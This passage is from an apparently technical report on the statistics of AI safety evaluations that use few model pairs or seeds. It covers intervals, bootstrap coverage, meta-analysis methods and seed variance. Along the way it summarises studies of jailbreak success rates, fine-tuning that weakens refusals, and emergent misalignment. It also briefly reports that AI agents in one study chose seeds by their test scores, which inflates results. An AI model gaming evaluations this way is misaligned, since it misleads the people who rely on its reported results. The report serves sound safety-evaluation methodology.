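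Some fields also require stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials of how access to AI affects people's performance, recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. A safety team that adopted this threshold would need nine straight wins in a sign test. With d = 1, it would need about 18 units instead of 10 for 80% power.

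### When no attack succeeds

Some safety claims involve no comparison. A team might test a defence against several attack families and find that none of them gets through. Let q be the share of all attack families that would get through. The probability that k randomly chosen families all fail is (1 − q)ᵏ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

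If q were any higher, a clean result would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Families tested, none successful | 95% upper bound on the share that would succeed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

After five clean families, nearly half of all families might still defeat the defence. Testing more prompts from the same five families doesn't change this. If 200 prompts from each family all failed, treating the 1,000 failures as independent would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the attack success rate, but only for new prompts from those families. Each family's result is also uncertain, since 200 failed prompts are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5%, which would be useful to an attacker who can try thousands of prompts.

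The formula assumes that the team drew the families at random from the population the claim covers, which is no more realistic for attacks than for model pairs. Teams test families that are already public, and the model's developers have probably trained against some of them, so the tested families are likely to be easier to stop than the rest. Attackers don't choose at random either. They look for whatever works, and one successful family may be enough, so a low share of successful families is only weak reassurance. The bound is best read as the strongest claim a clean result could support under favourable assumptions.

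Bounding one system's failure rate is still easier than showing that one system fails less often than another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats these two tasks separately for prompts. If a model gives an unsafe answer to 1% of prompts, a test needs about 4,670 prompts per model to detect a halving of that rate with 80% power. By the formula above, 299 prompts without a failure are enough to put the rate below 1%. A few hundred prompts can therefore be enough to bound one model's failure rate but far too few to show that a new method lowered it.

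### Claims that a method does no harm

Safety methods can make a model less useful, for example by making it refuse reasonable requests. Suppose a team measures this effect on four model pairs and finds changes of −3, 1, −2 and 0 points. The average drop is 1 point and the p-value is 0.35. The team can't conclude that the method preserves usefulness, because the 95% interval runs from a drop of 3.9 points to a gain of 1.9.

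To support a claim of no harm, the team needs a non-inferiority test. The team first sets a margin, the largest drop it would accept, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger drop. The usual test computes a one-sided 95% lower limit for the change and compares it with the margin. Here the limit is −3.1 points, so the method passes with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 2 points. The team has to fix the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise it can choose one that its result satisfies.

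The design comes from drug trials, where the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on it in 2016, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*. Equivalence testing is a related method that sets a margin on both sides. *Beyond “non-significant” results* (2026) recommends it for distinguishing evidence that two things are practically the same from inconclusive evidence. The analyst runs two one-sided tests, one against a difference above the upper margin and one against a difference below the lower margin. This is equivalent to checking whether a 90% interval lies entirely between the two margins.

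A result of "not significantly different" can be very weak evidence that two agents perform practically the same. On the 48-task benchmark, Srinivasan and Menzies could not statistically separate 40% of the pairs of agents, but only 4.8% of the pairs had a 90% interval entirely within 10 points of zero. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods by which AI models train on their own outputs, recommends that researchers state a test's power whenever they report that it found no significant difference.

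Showing non-inferiority takes more held-out units when the margin is small. Suppose the changes in usefulness have a standard deviation of 1.8 points and the team sets a margin of 2 points. If the true drop is zero, seven pairs give 80% power to show non-inferiority. If the true drop is 1 point, which is still acceptable, the team needs more than twenty pairs for the same power, because it has to distinguish a drop of 1 from a drop of 2.

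### Why significant results from small tests overstate the gain

Low power also makes significant results a biased sample of all results. When the standard error is large, only a large estimate can reach significance, so if the true gain is small, every significant estimate is too large.

Gelman and Carlin measure this with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. At 80% power the ratio is only 1.12. One of their examples is a psychology study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different points in their menstrual cycle. Based on past election polling, they judged that even a true difference of 2 points would be on the high side. If the true difference were 2 points, the study would have had 6% power, and a significant result would overstate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and have the wrong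 sign 24% of the time.

Studies in other fields have also found that low power exaggerates significant results. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) reports a median power of 13% for its trials, which gives an exaggeration ratio of about 2.9. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that in natural language processing, significant differences between models become more exaggerated as test sets get smaller.

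With only a few units, estimating the spread from the same few gains creates another problem. In the four-pair design, with a true gain of 4 points and a true standard deviation of 5.2, about one study in five reaches significance, and the average estimated gain in those studies is about 6.5 points. Their estimated standard deviation is also only a little over half the true one, because a study whose four gains happen to fall close together is more likely to reach significance. A reader of the significant studies would therefore overestimate both the gain and its consistency from pair to pair. Trying many methods and reporting the best one adds a further upward bias.

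In *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (Lakens, 2025) and the journal article *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, the psychologist Daniël Lakens and his co-authors argue that exaggeration ratios help neither to design studies nor to interpret results. Part of their argument is that researchers should stop testing against a gain of exactly zero and instead test whether the effect exceeds a minimum size that matters. This would keep trivially small gains from counting as successes, but it requires more units. If the true gain is 5 points with a standard deviation of 5, showing that it exceeds zero takes ten units, and showing that it exceeds 2 points takes 24. A significant estimate from a small study would also still tend to be too large, so a team can plan around a minimum gain and still treat the first significant estimate as probably too high.

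### Dividing a fixed budget

Most teams can't keep adding units until they have enough power, so they have to decide how to use limited compute. The improvement that takes the least compute is pairing, which here means running both methods on the same units. Suppose accuracy under either method has a standard deviation of 10 points across model pairs, and the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.9. The gains then have a standard deviation of only 4.5 points. A paired study needs nine model pairs to detect a 5-point gain, whereas testing each method on a separate set would take 64 pairs per method, or 128 in total. Pairing also saves training runs, because both students can share one teacher and one ceiling model.

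Next, the team has to choose between more pairs and more seeds. Each pair-seed combination takes four training runs, so a budget of 48 runs allows twelve combinations. The table assumes that scores run from 0 to 1, with 200 prompts per student, and that the standard deviations are 0.15 between pairs, 0.10 between seeds and 0.5 between prompts, as in the earlier worked example.

| Pairs | Seeds per pair | 95% interval | Smallest gain detected with 80% power |
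|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | ±0.12 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 2 | ±0.18 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 3 | ±0.26 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 4 | ±0.40 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 6 | ±1.40 | 1.8 |

All five designs use the same number of training runs, so only the unit term of the variance differs between rows, and it is always smaller with more pairs. The design in the last row can't detect any gain, because the gain would have to exceed 1, the maximum on this scale.

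A new pair may cost more than its training runs, however, because suitable models take time to find. If preparing a pair has a fixed cost, the number of seeds that gives the smallest variance for a given budget is about

seeds per pair = √((fixed cost per pair / cost per seed) × (seed variance / unit variance))

With the variances above, a second seed per pair becomes worthwhile only when preparing a pair takes about as many resources as running nine seeds. The formula also slightly overstates the value of extra seeds, because it ignores the larger multiplier that comes with fewer pairs. A team might still want a second seed for other reasons, such as checking whether a bad result on one pair came from an unlucky training run.

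A lineage cost Lehmann and Vahdati $671 on average, and they estimated that evaluating every version of every harness ten times instead of once would add about $145,000. On their estimate of the noise in a single evaluation, even unlimited repeats would only lower the smallest detectable gain from about 6.5 points to 5.9. The same $145,000 would buy about 216 more lineages, enough to detect a gain of just over 2 points. However, they measured the noise on only one harness. If the noise had a standard deviation of 8 points instead of 4, unlimited repeats would lower the detectable gain to 2.1 points, so repeats could be a reasonable use of money.

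Adding prompts made almost no difference in the earlier worked example, and repeating the same prompts helps only up to a limit. Miller calculates that with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By his formula, no number of repeats could reduce it below 6.6 points.

Rare failures are an exception. If the baseline gives unsafe answers to 1% of prompts and the new method halves this, the true gain on a pair is half a percentage point. With 200 prompts, the noise in that pair's measured gain has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, which is larger than the gain. With 2,000 prompts it falls to about 0.3. A team that studies rare failures should therefore use enough prompts per unit to detect them, then spend the rest of its budget on more units.

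### When a few units are enough

Large effects can sometimes be detected with small samples. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that, with typical run-to-run variation, detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs per agent and detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9, while a 10-point improvement might show up in a single run of each agent. These figures are for one agent on one benchmark, where variation between runs is the only source of noise.

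To support a claim about units in general, a gain has to be large compared with the spread between units. A gain of 20 points with a standard deviation of 5 gives d = 4, and three units are enough for 80% power. With a standard deviation of 15, the same gain needs seven units. Large average gains often come with large spreads, because a method that helps a lot in one setting may not help in another, as with the confidence training that Burns and colleagues tested. In Lehmann and Vahdati's study, one lineage improved by 31 points on average when they repeated its evaluation three times, with an interval from 10 to 52. A second lineage reproducibly got worse by 17 points. Each result is good evidence about its own lineage but a poor guide to the average of 2.8.

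The argument also assumes that the gains follow a bell curve, which nobody can check with three or four units. Without that assumption, the sign test's minimum of six units applies, however large the gains are.

Knowledge from outside the data can make up for having few held-out units. If a defence removes a tool that an attack needs, it should stop that attack on any model, and a few tests are enough to check the implementation. Changes to training rarely have such an argument behind them, so most of the evidence that they generalize has to come from testing on many held-out units.

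## Simulations: which intervals and tests hold up with few units

The t interval assumes that gains follow a bell curve, and three or four units are too few to check this. Many researchers avoid the assumption by using the bootstrap, which treats the observed units as a stand-in for the whole population. The bootstrap draws as many units as the data contain, with replacement, so the same unit can appear more than once or not at all. It averages their gains and repeats the process thousands of times. The percentile bootstrap interval spans the middle 95% of those averages. The cluster bootstrap, which some published benchmarks use, resamples whole units instead of single prompts or runs.

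With three units, the 95% percentile bootstrap interval is the range of the three results. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely resamples, and one of them consists of the lowest gain three times. Its probability is 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at the bottom, so the lower limit is the lowest gain. By the same argument, the upper limit is the highest gain. The interval misses the population median whenever all three gains fall on the same side of it, which happens 2 times in 8, so it covers the median only 75% of the time. If gains are distributed symmetrically, the population mean equals the median, so the interval covers the mean 75% of the time too.

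Running more resamples doesn't help, because three units have only 10 distinct resamples (ignoring order), four have 35 and five have 126. No resample can have an average outside the range of the observed gains, which limits coverage. The last column below is approximate and assumes a normal distribution.

| Units | Distinct resamples | Highest possible coverage of the median | Coverage of the average |
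|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 35 | 88% | 80% |
| 5 | 126 | 94% | 84% |
| 10 | 92,378 | 99.8% | 90% |
| 15 | about 78 million | over 99.9% | 92% |

For the four invented model pairs, with gains of 10, 2, 6 and −2 points, the percentile bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 8, about half as wide as the t interval of −4.2 to 12.2. The bootstrap uses the spread of the observed gains, which in small samples is on average smaller than the true spread, and it ignores the uncertainty in estimating that spread from four values.

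Most methods are too complicated to check by hand, so statisticians use coverage studies. They simulate a population with a known average, draw a small sample, compute the interval and record whether it contains that average, then repeat this thousands of times. Many of these studies set the true effect to zero and measure the false positive rate, which should be 5% for a 95% interval.

### Few clusters in economics

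Economists often study policies that vary by state or region, with thousands of people in each. Each state or region is a cluster and corresponds to a held-out unit. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, examined designs with five to thirty clusters. Standard tests with clustered standard errors, the kind Evan Miller recommends for language-model evaluations, rejected a true null hypothesis about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Better bootstrap methods brought this down to 5%.

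The method that became most popular is the wild cluster bootstrap. It doesn't resample clusters. As *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023) explains, it draws one random number per cluster and multiplies all of that cluster's residuals by it, whereas the ordinary wild bootstrap draws one number per observation. For a test of whether the average gain is zero, this becomes a simple procedure:

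1. Assume that the true average gain is zero.
2. Toss a coin for each unit, and reverse the sign of its gain if the coin lands tails.
3. Compute the t statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, from the new gains.
4. Repeat for every pattern of signs. The p-value is the share of patterns with a t statistic at least as far from zero as the real one.

The four invented pairs have 16 possible sign patterns, and 6 are at least as extreme as the observed one, so p = 0.375. The test is accurate when gains are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, whatever the shape of their distribution. But like the sign test, it cannot reach significance with five or fewer units.

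*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied economists, notes that the wild cluster bootstrap performs worse with fewer clusters and with clusters that differ more from one another, and that its performance also depends on how many clusters were treated. With only one treated cluster, the usual version may almost never reject the null hypothesis, while other methods generally reject it far too often. A safety team faces this problem if it tries a new method on one model pair and compares the result with baseline results from other pairs, and can avoid it by running both methods on every pair.

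Unequal cluster sizes can make tests unreliable even when there are many clusters. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) simulated 50 clusters with sizes proportional to the number of companies incorporated in each US state, and always treated the largest, Delaware. Rejection frequencies were below 7% with 20 to 41 treated clusters, but that range excludes designs with few treated clusters.

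*Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the wild cluster bootstrap with random signs is wrong, even with unlimited clusters, if cluster totals have such extreme outliers that their variance is infinite. This is unlikely to matter for accuracy gains if each unit has equal weight, because the gains can't exceed 100 points.

When pairs combine the same weak and strong models, their results cluster by both weak model and strong model. *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* (2017) simulated 5,000 samples with two-way clustering, using 1,000 bootstrap draws for each. False-positive rates approached 5% as the number of clusters in both dimensions grew. Resampling the average was not clearly better than using a normal approximation, but resampling the t statistic consistently gave rates closer to 5%. These results offer little reassurance about nine pairs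 built from three weak and three strong models.

### Few studies in medicine

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials of one treatment, often very few. The standard DerSimonian-Laird method estimates how much the true effect varies between trials, gives more weight to the more precise trials, and multiplies the standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% interval. The Hartung-Knapp method keeps the same weighted average but computes the standard error from the observed scatter of trial results around that average. It takes the multiplier from the t distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are trials.

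IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, compared the two methods on simulated meta-analyses of 2 to 20 trials. They ran 10,000 simulations for each scenario, with the true average effect set to zero. The table gives the range of false-positive rates for continuous outcomes when real differences between trials made up 25% to 90% of the variation. In the unequal case, one trial is ten times as large as the others.

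| Trials | Standard, equal sizes | Hartung-Knapp, equal sizes | Standard, one large trial | Hartung-Knapp, one large trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6–25% | 4.7–5.4% | 14–31% | 6.5–9.2% |
| 3 | 6–18% | 4.7–5.6% | 14–22% | 7.1–10.7% |
| 4 | 6–14% | 4.5–5.5% | 13–17% | 5.9–10.5% |
| 5 | 6–13% | 4.7–5.5% | 12–15% | 5.3–9.9% |
| 10 | 6–9% | 4.8–5.6% | 9–10% | 5.3–8.8% |
| 20 | 6–7% | 4.6–5.3% | 7–8% | 4.9–7.2% |

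The Hartung-Knapp method is accurate for trials of equal size, even with only two. When every trial has the same weight, it gives exactly the t interval on the individual results, so a safety team that runs the same prompts and seeds on every pair and computes a t interval across pairs is already using it. The method becomes less accurate when one trial is much more precise than the rest. A team with ten times as many prompts for one pair can avoid this problem by weighting each pair's gain equally, which loses little precision when most of the variation is between pairs.

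The choice of method often changes published conclusions. IntHout and colleagues reanalysed 689 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. Of the 315 results that were significant with the standard method, 79 lost significance with Hartung-Knapp. Among the 315, 50 were based on at most five trials of very unequal size, and 27 of those lost significance.

The Hartung-Knapp interval can become arbitrarily short when the results happen to agree closely. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, tested a version whose estimated standard error is never smaller than the standard method's. This version rarely gives too many false positives, but it is very conservative with few studies, especially two.

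For three studies of a genetic variant in children with arthritis, the standard and Hartung-Knapp intervals excluded zero, but the modified interval included it. All three estimates of the variance between studies were zero, yet the 95% interval for that variance still allowed for 90% of the variation to be real differences. Results that agree across three units are therefore weak evidence that a method works equally well everywhere.

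In *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017) consider the modification a suitable replacement for the standard method but recommend running conventional analyses alongside it. Röver and colleagues describe the choice of method for two studies as one between too many false positives and too little power, and cite a view that the problem is effectively unsolved.

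### Few seeds in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning faced the problem of small samples before it drew much attention in language-model evaluation. Each training run is expensive, and the same algorithm can score very differently with another random seed. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explained how to choose the number of seeds for a t-test or a bootstrap test, and showed that actual error rates can differ from the intended ones when a test's assumptions are violated. In 2019 they compared a wider set of tests in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

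Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied benchmarks with many games and only a few runs on each. They recommended bootstrap intervals and released a software library, rliable, to compute them. Their bootstrap resamples the runs within each game and keeps the set of games fixed, so it supports claims about new runs on the same games. Similarly, resampling seeds within the four invented pairs would support claims about those pairs only.

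Having many games doesn't remove the small-sample problem either. With three runs per game, resampling runs within each game gives on average only two-thirds of the correct variance for the mean score. The 95% interval is about 18% too narrow and contains the true mean about 89% of the time.

### Few questions in language-model evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran similar simulations for tests scored as right or wrong. They drew 100 true accuracies and, for each one, simulated 200 tests of each length (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual 95% interval, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, in large samples. Even with 100 questions, this interval covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also covered it too rarely.

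One reason is that the usual interval has no width when a model gets every question right or every question wrong, because the estimated standard error is then zero. In the simulated set-up, where every true accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely, this happens in half of all three-question tests, so the interval can't cover the true accuracy in more than half of them.

For a single accuracy, they recommend either the Wilson score interval, which works well near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. A team can use the same methods when it counts how many attack families get through a defence. If none of five succeeds, the usual interval contains only 0%, whereas the Wilson upper limit is 43% and the Bayesian one is 46%, close to the 45% from the earlier bound.

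Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that come in clusters. Miller's clustered standard errors did not give correct coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster gave correct coverage at every sample size, and it still came close to the intended coverage when the true accuracies didn't match the prior. However, the tests with fixed accuracies still used a spread between clusters drawn from the distribution the analysis assumed, so they don't show what happens when the prior on that spread is wrong.

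*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared a wider range of methods on samples of 15 to 100 items, using synthetic data and subsets of real benchmark results. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every case, and for paired right-or-wrong scores, none of them reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. The smooth bootstrap, a variant, worked well on other kinds of score, but its intervals became too wide as samples grew.

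Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about paired comparisons. In Arawjo's simulations, a simple formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method, which got worse beyond about 125 items. Arawjo used 300 simulated data sets per setting for the paired intervals, so each coverage estimate has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, and small differences between methods could be chance.

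Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. These are items within one test, which are usually easier to add than model pairs, so a team with four pairs can't simply follow that rule.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Röver and colleagues suggest Bayesian methods, along with outside evidence about how much effects usually vary, as a way forward for very small numbers of studies. A hierarchical Bayesian model does this by describing each level of the data separately. For the four invented pairs it has these parts:

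1. Each pair's measured gain is its true gain plus noise. With three seeds per pair, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.
2. The true gains follow a bell curve. Its centre is the average gain over all pairs, and its standard deviation is the between-unit spread.
3. The analyst gives a prior for the average and for the spread, which is a probability distribution over the values they could plausibly have.
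4. A computer weighs every combination of average and spread by how well it predicts the four measured gains. The result is the posterior distribution, and the middle 95% of it is the 95% credible interval.

Unlike a confidence interval, a 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and the priors are right.

The model also moves each pair's estimate towards the average (partial pooling), and moves it further when the noise is large compared with the spread. If the spread is 5 points, pair A's measured gain of 10 becomes about 9.7. If the spread is only 1 point, most of the difference between pair A and the others must be noise, and its estimate falls to 6.4. Treating every pair separately amounts to assuming an unlimited spread, and pooling all the answers amounts to assuming a spread of zero.

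Luettgau and colleagues built HiBayES to fit models like this to AI evaluations, both question sets and tests of AI agents. It is intended partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The US standards agency NIST compared a related family, generalized linear mixed models, with simpler methods on real and simulated benchmarks. When well specified, the mixed models gave similar accuracy estimates and estimated uncertainty more efficiently. They make more assumptions and provide some ways to check them, but four units give little data for those checks.

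### How far the prior decides the answer

The prior on the between-unit spread matters most because four gains provide little information about it. The table shows the posterior for the four invented pairs under four priors on that spread. Each prior is half of a bell curve centred on zero, since a spread can't be negative, and a larger scale makes larger spreads more probable. The prior on the average gain is flat, so it doesn't favour any value.

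| Scale of the prior | 95% of the prior lies below | 95% credible interval for the average gain | Probability that the average gain is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.0 points | 1.1 to 6.9 | over 99% |
| 2 points | 3.9 points | 0.0 to 8.0 | 98% |
| 5 points | 9.8 points | −2.0 to 10.0 | 92% |
| 10 points | 19.6 points | −3.9 to 11.9 | 88% |

Every row uses the same data, but an analyst who expects methods to behave similarly on all pairs would conclude that this one works, while an analyst who expects large differences between pairs would not. The first prior conflicts with the observed scatter. The data don't clearly rule out the others, because the confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.9 to 19 points. The widest prior gives almost the same answer as the t interval.

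If a team had sixteen pairs with the same average and scatter, the interval would be 1.7 to 6.3 with the 2-point prior and 1.2 to 6.8 with the 10-point prior. Both analysts would conclude that the average gain is positive.

With three or four units, a Bayesian analysis is only as reliable as the evidence for its prior. The best evidence would be the spread of gains from similar methods on many model pairs. Without it, a team can report the result under both a narrow and a wide prior to show whether the conclusion depends on which one is used. Choosing the narrow prior after seeing the gains has the same problem as choosing a non-inferiority margin after seeing the data.

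### Methods for 2–5, 6–15 and more than 15 units

With two to five units, the t interval on the unit-level gains is the best default, because it holds its coverage in simulations when gains are normally distributed and units have similar precision. If precision differs a lot between units, the modified Hartung-Knapp interval is a safer check. The percentile bootstrap is unsuitable, and sign-based tests can't reach significance. With so few units, a team should also report every gain. With only two, the t interval is too wide to be useful, so reporting more than the two results adds little.

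With six to fifteen units, a team can check the t-test against the sign-flipping test, which doesn't assume normality. If they disagree, one or two units are probably driving the result. Percentile bootstrap intervals still contain the true value only about 87% to 92% of the time. A hierarchical model becomes more useful, especially if the units differ in their numbers of prompts or seeds, but its results still need to be compared under different priors.

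With more than fifteen units, the t interval, the Hartung-Knapp interval and the wild cluster bootstrap should usually give similar answers. The structure of the data then matters more than which of the three is used. Hartung-Knapp or a hierarchical model is appropriate when the units are unequal. If units share weak or strong models, the method should cluster by both weak and strong model.

### What the simulations assume

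Nearly all of these simulations draw units independently from the population the claim covers and assume that nobody used the held-out results to improve the method. Hand-picked model pairs violate the first assumption, and none of the methods above can correct for variation missing from the sample.

The shape of the distribution of true effects may be a bigger problem for safety methods than for medical treatments. The meta-analysis simulations draw true effects from a normal distribution, but a safety method may work about equally well on most models and fail badly on a few. Suppose a method gains 5 points on 90% of pairs and loses 45 on the other 10%, so its true average gain is zero. A test on four pairs will contain no failing pair 66% of the time. The four gains will then all be close to 5, and both the t interval and the bootstrap interval will be narrow and exclude zero. With fifteen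 pairs, the test will still contain no failing pair 21% of the time.

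## Training experiments: variation across seeds, model sizes and model pairs

The worked example in the theory used assumed standard deviations of 0.15 between units and 0.10 between seeds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Experiments that repeat the same training can measure these values, but they are expensive, so researchers often repeat only the last stage of training, or only the sampling of answers, on one or two models.

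### Sources of variance in machine-learning benchmarks

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much each source of randomness changes a result on five tasks, including image classification and sentiment analysis. For each source, such as the initial weights or the order of the training examples, the researchers trained a model 200 times, using a new seed for that source each time and holding the others fixed.

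Drawing a new sample of data changed the results most. On the classification tasks, this variance was about as large as expected from the limited number of test examples, so it corresponds largely to the prompt term in the variance formula. Changing the initial weights, which researchers often treat as enough repetition, generally caused less than half as much variance. Repeating the automated search for hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) caused about as much variance as changing the initial weights. The total variation was about as large as the improvements that successive papers had reported on the same benchmarks.

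They recommend randomising as many of these sources as possible in every run. They estimate that this comes closer to the ideal procedure, which repeats everything including the hyperparameter search, with about a fiftieth of the computation. The team with four model pairs could do this by also drawing a new sample of training examples for each seed. The study used a single model design for each of its five tasks, though, so it doesn't show how much results vary between models.

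### Repeating safety training

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this effect varies with the seed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, with five seeds for each of the four combinations, and tested every model on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Five values from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so this range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, and less in the other cases.

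Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, so one seed would have been enough to find that effect. Sampling with more randomness had a smaller effect, making the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team using one seed could have concluded the opposite.

*DACE* (2026) compares two methods that train a model against an attacker that evolves alongside it, with three seeds each on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the average attack success rates differed by 12.83 points, with standard deviations across seeds of 1.55 and 0.70. On a test of whether the model still answers harmless requests, the averages differed by 0.03 points, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.23, so the paper treats any ordering of the two methods there as noise. The three seeds are enough to answer both questions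 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the sample size for a claim about models in general is still one.

A very small test can hide the variation between training runs. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) trained the same defence twice and found refusal rates of 20% and 40% after an attack, a difference of two refusals on ten prompts. A rate of 50% on ten prompts has a 95% interval from 24% to 76%, so these results can't show whether the training itself was unstable.

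### Two seeds on thirteen models

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of some models to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied it in GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two seeds. Every trained model completed 240 sentence openings three times, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the secure model's average score minus the insecure model's. The table shows the five open models with a significant effect on at least one seed.

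| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed | Average | Significant on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 3.7 | both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.1 | both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1.5 | second seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1.8 | second seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.7 | second seed |

Schreiber and Goldstein count only the first two models as showing consistent emergent misalignment, but the average effect was larger in Llama-3.1-70B than in Qwen3-235B. The number of significant seeds is a poor way to compare models because it also depends on how noisy each model's scores are.

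For these five models, the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.66 points. After subtracting the seed noise, the standard deviation between models is about 1.1, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.73. These estimates are rough because each model has only two seeds, the minimum for estimating seed variance, and the table leaves out the models that showed no effect.

The second seed also gave the larger effect in all five models. One seed or the other would do this by chance one time in sixteen, so the pattern may mean nothing. It's also possible that the second seed put the training examples in an order that produces more misalignment in every model, in which case the seed effect would be shared between the models.

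Repeating a training run with different seeds doesn't show how much the results depend on how researchers prepare the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced emergent misalignment, then reversed it with further training, and found that both effects were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data.

### Repeating the pretraining run

These studies started from finished models and repeated the last stage of training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, also varied the much more expensive pretraining stage. They used existing models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 different mixtures of data with three seeds per mixture. They gave each of the 75 models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and collected 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts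 from each of the 150 resulting models.

The variance between models in how often they failed to refuse had three parts:

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run on the same data | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Order of examples in safety training | 19% | 11% to 37% |

A team that repeats only the safety training on one pretrained model therefore sees about a fifth of the variance, and less than half of the standard deviation, found across all these models. The intraclass correlation between safety-trained copies of the same pretrained model is about 0.81. These figures apply to the failure rate itself. Comparing two safety methods on the same pretrained models would cancel some of this variance, but the study doesn't show how much.

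Which prompts worked depended mostly on the pretraining run. Chang and colleagues correlated how often each prompt got past different models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers. The correlation was 0.984 between two copies of the same pretrained model. It fell to 0.811 with a new pretraining run on the same data, and to 0.779 with a new run on different data. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on a model was still the best in 67% of comparisons after new safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run.

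Retraining a model with the same seed does not reproduce it. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more with its original seed on their own hardware. The new models resembled the original and each other only slightly more than models trained with different seeds resemble one another. Small numerical differences in GPU computations were enough to make the two new runs diverge.

### Seeds that don't repeat training

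Some papers report a spread across seeds without retraining any models. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tests a method that rescales some of a model's weights, using five seeds on six models. The seeds change only how the models sample their answers to 100 attack prompts. The safety rate of the original models had standard deviations of up to 4.8 points across seeds. With 100 prompts, sampling noise alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points, so this spread does not measure variation between training runs.

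*SHARD* (2026) did not have the compute budget to retrain every model with several seeds, so it sampled answers to 50 prompts five times from two already trained models. It notes that this is no substitute for retraining.

The best of ten seeds scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the seed by its test score, as the AI agents of Wen and colleagues did, inflates the result even if the method has no effect.

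### Weak-to-strong results across sizes and tasks

Burns and colleagues trained pairs of teacher and student models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and reward modelling. The models' sizes spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. With plain training on the teacher's labels, students outperformed their teachers in nearly every combination of sizes. They recovered part of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels, and the share recovered depended on the type of task.

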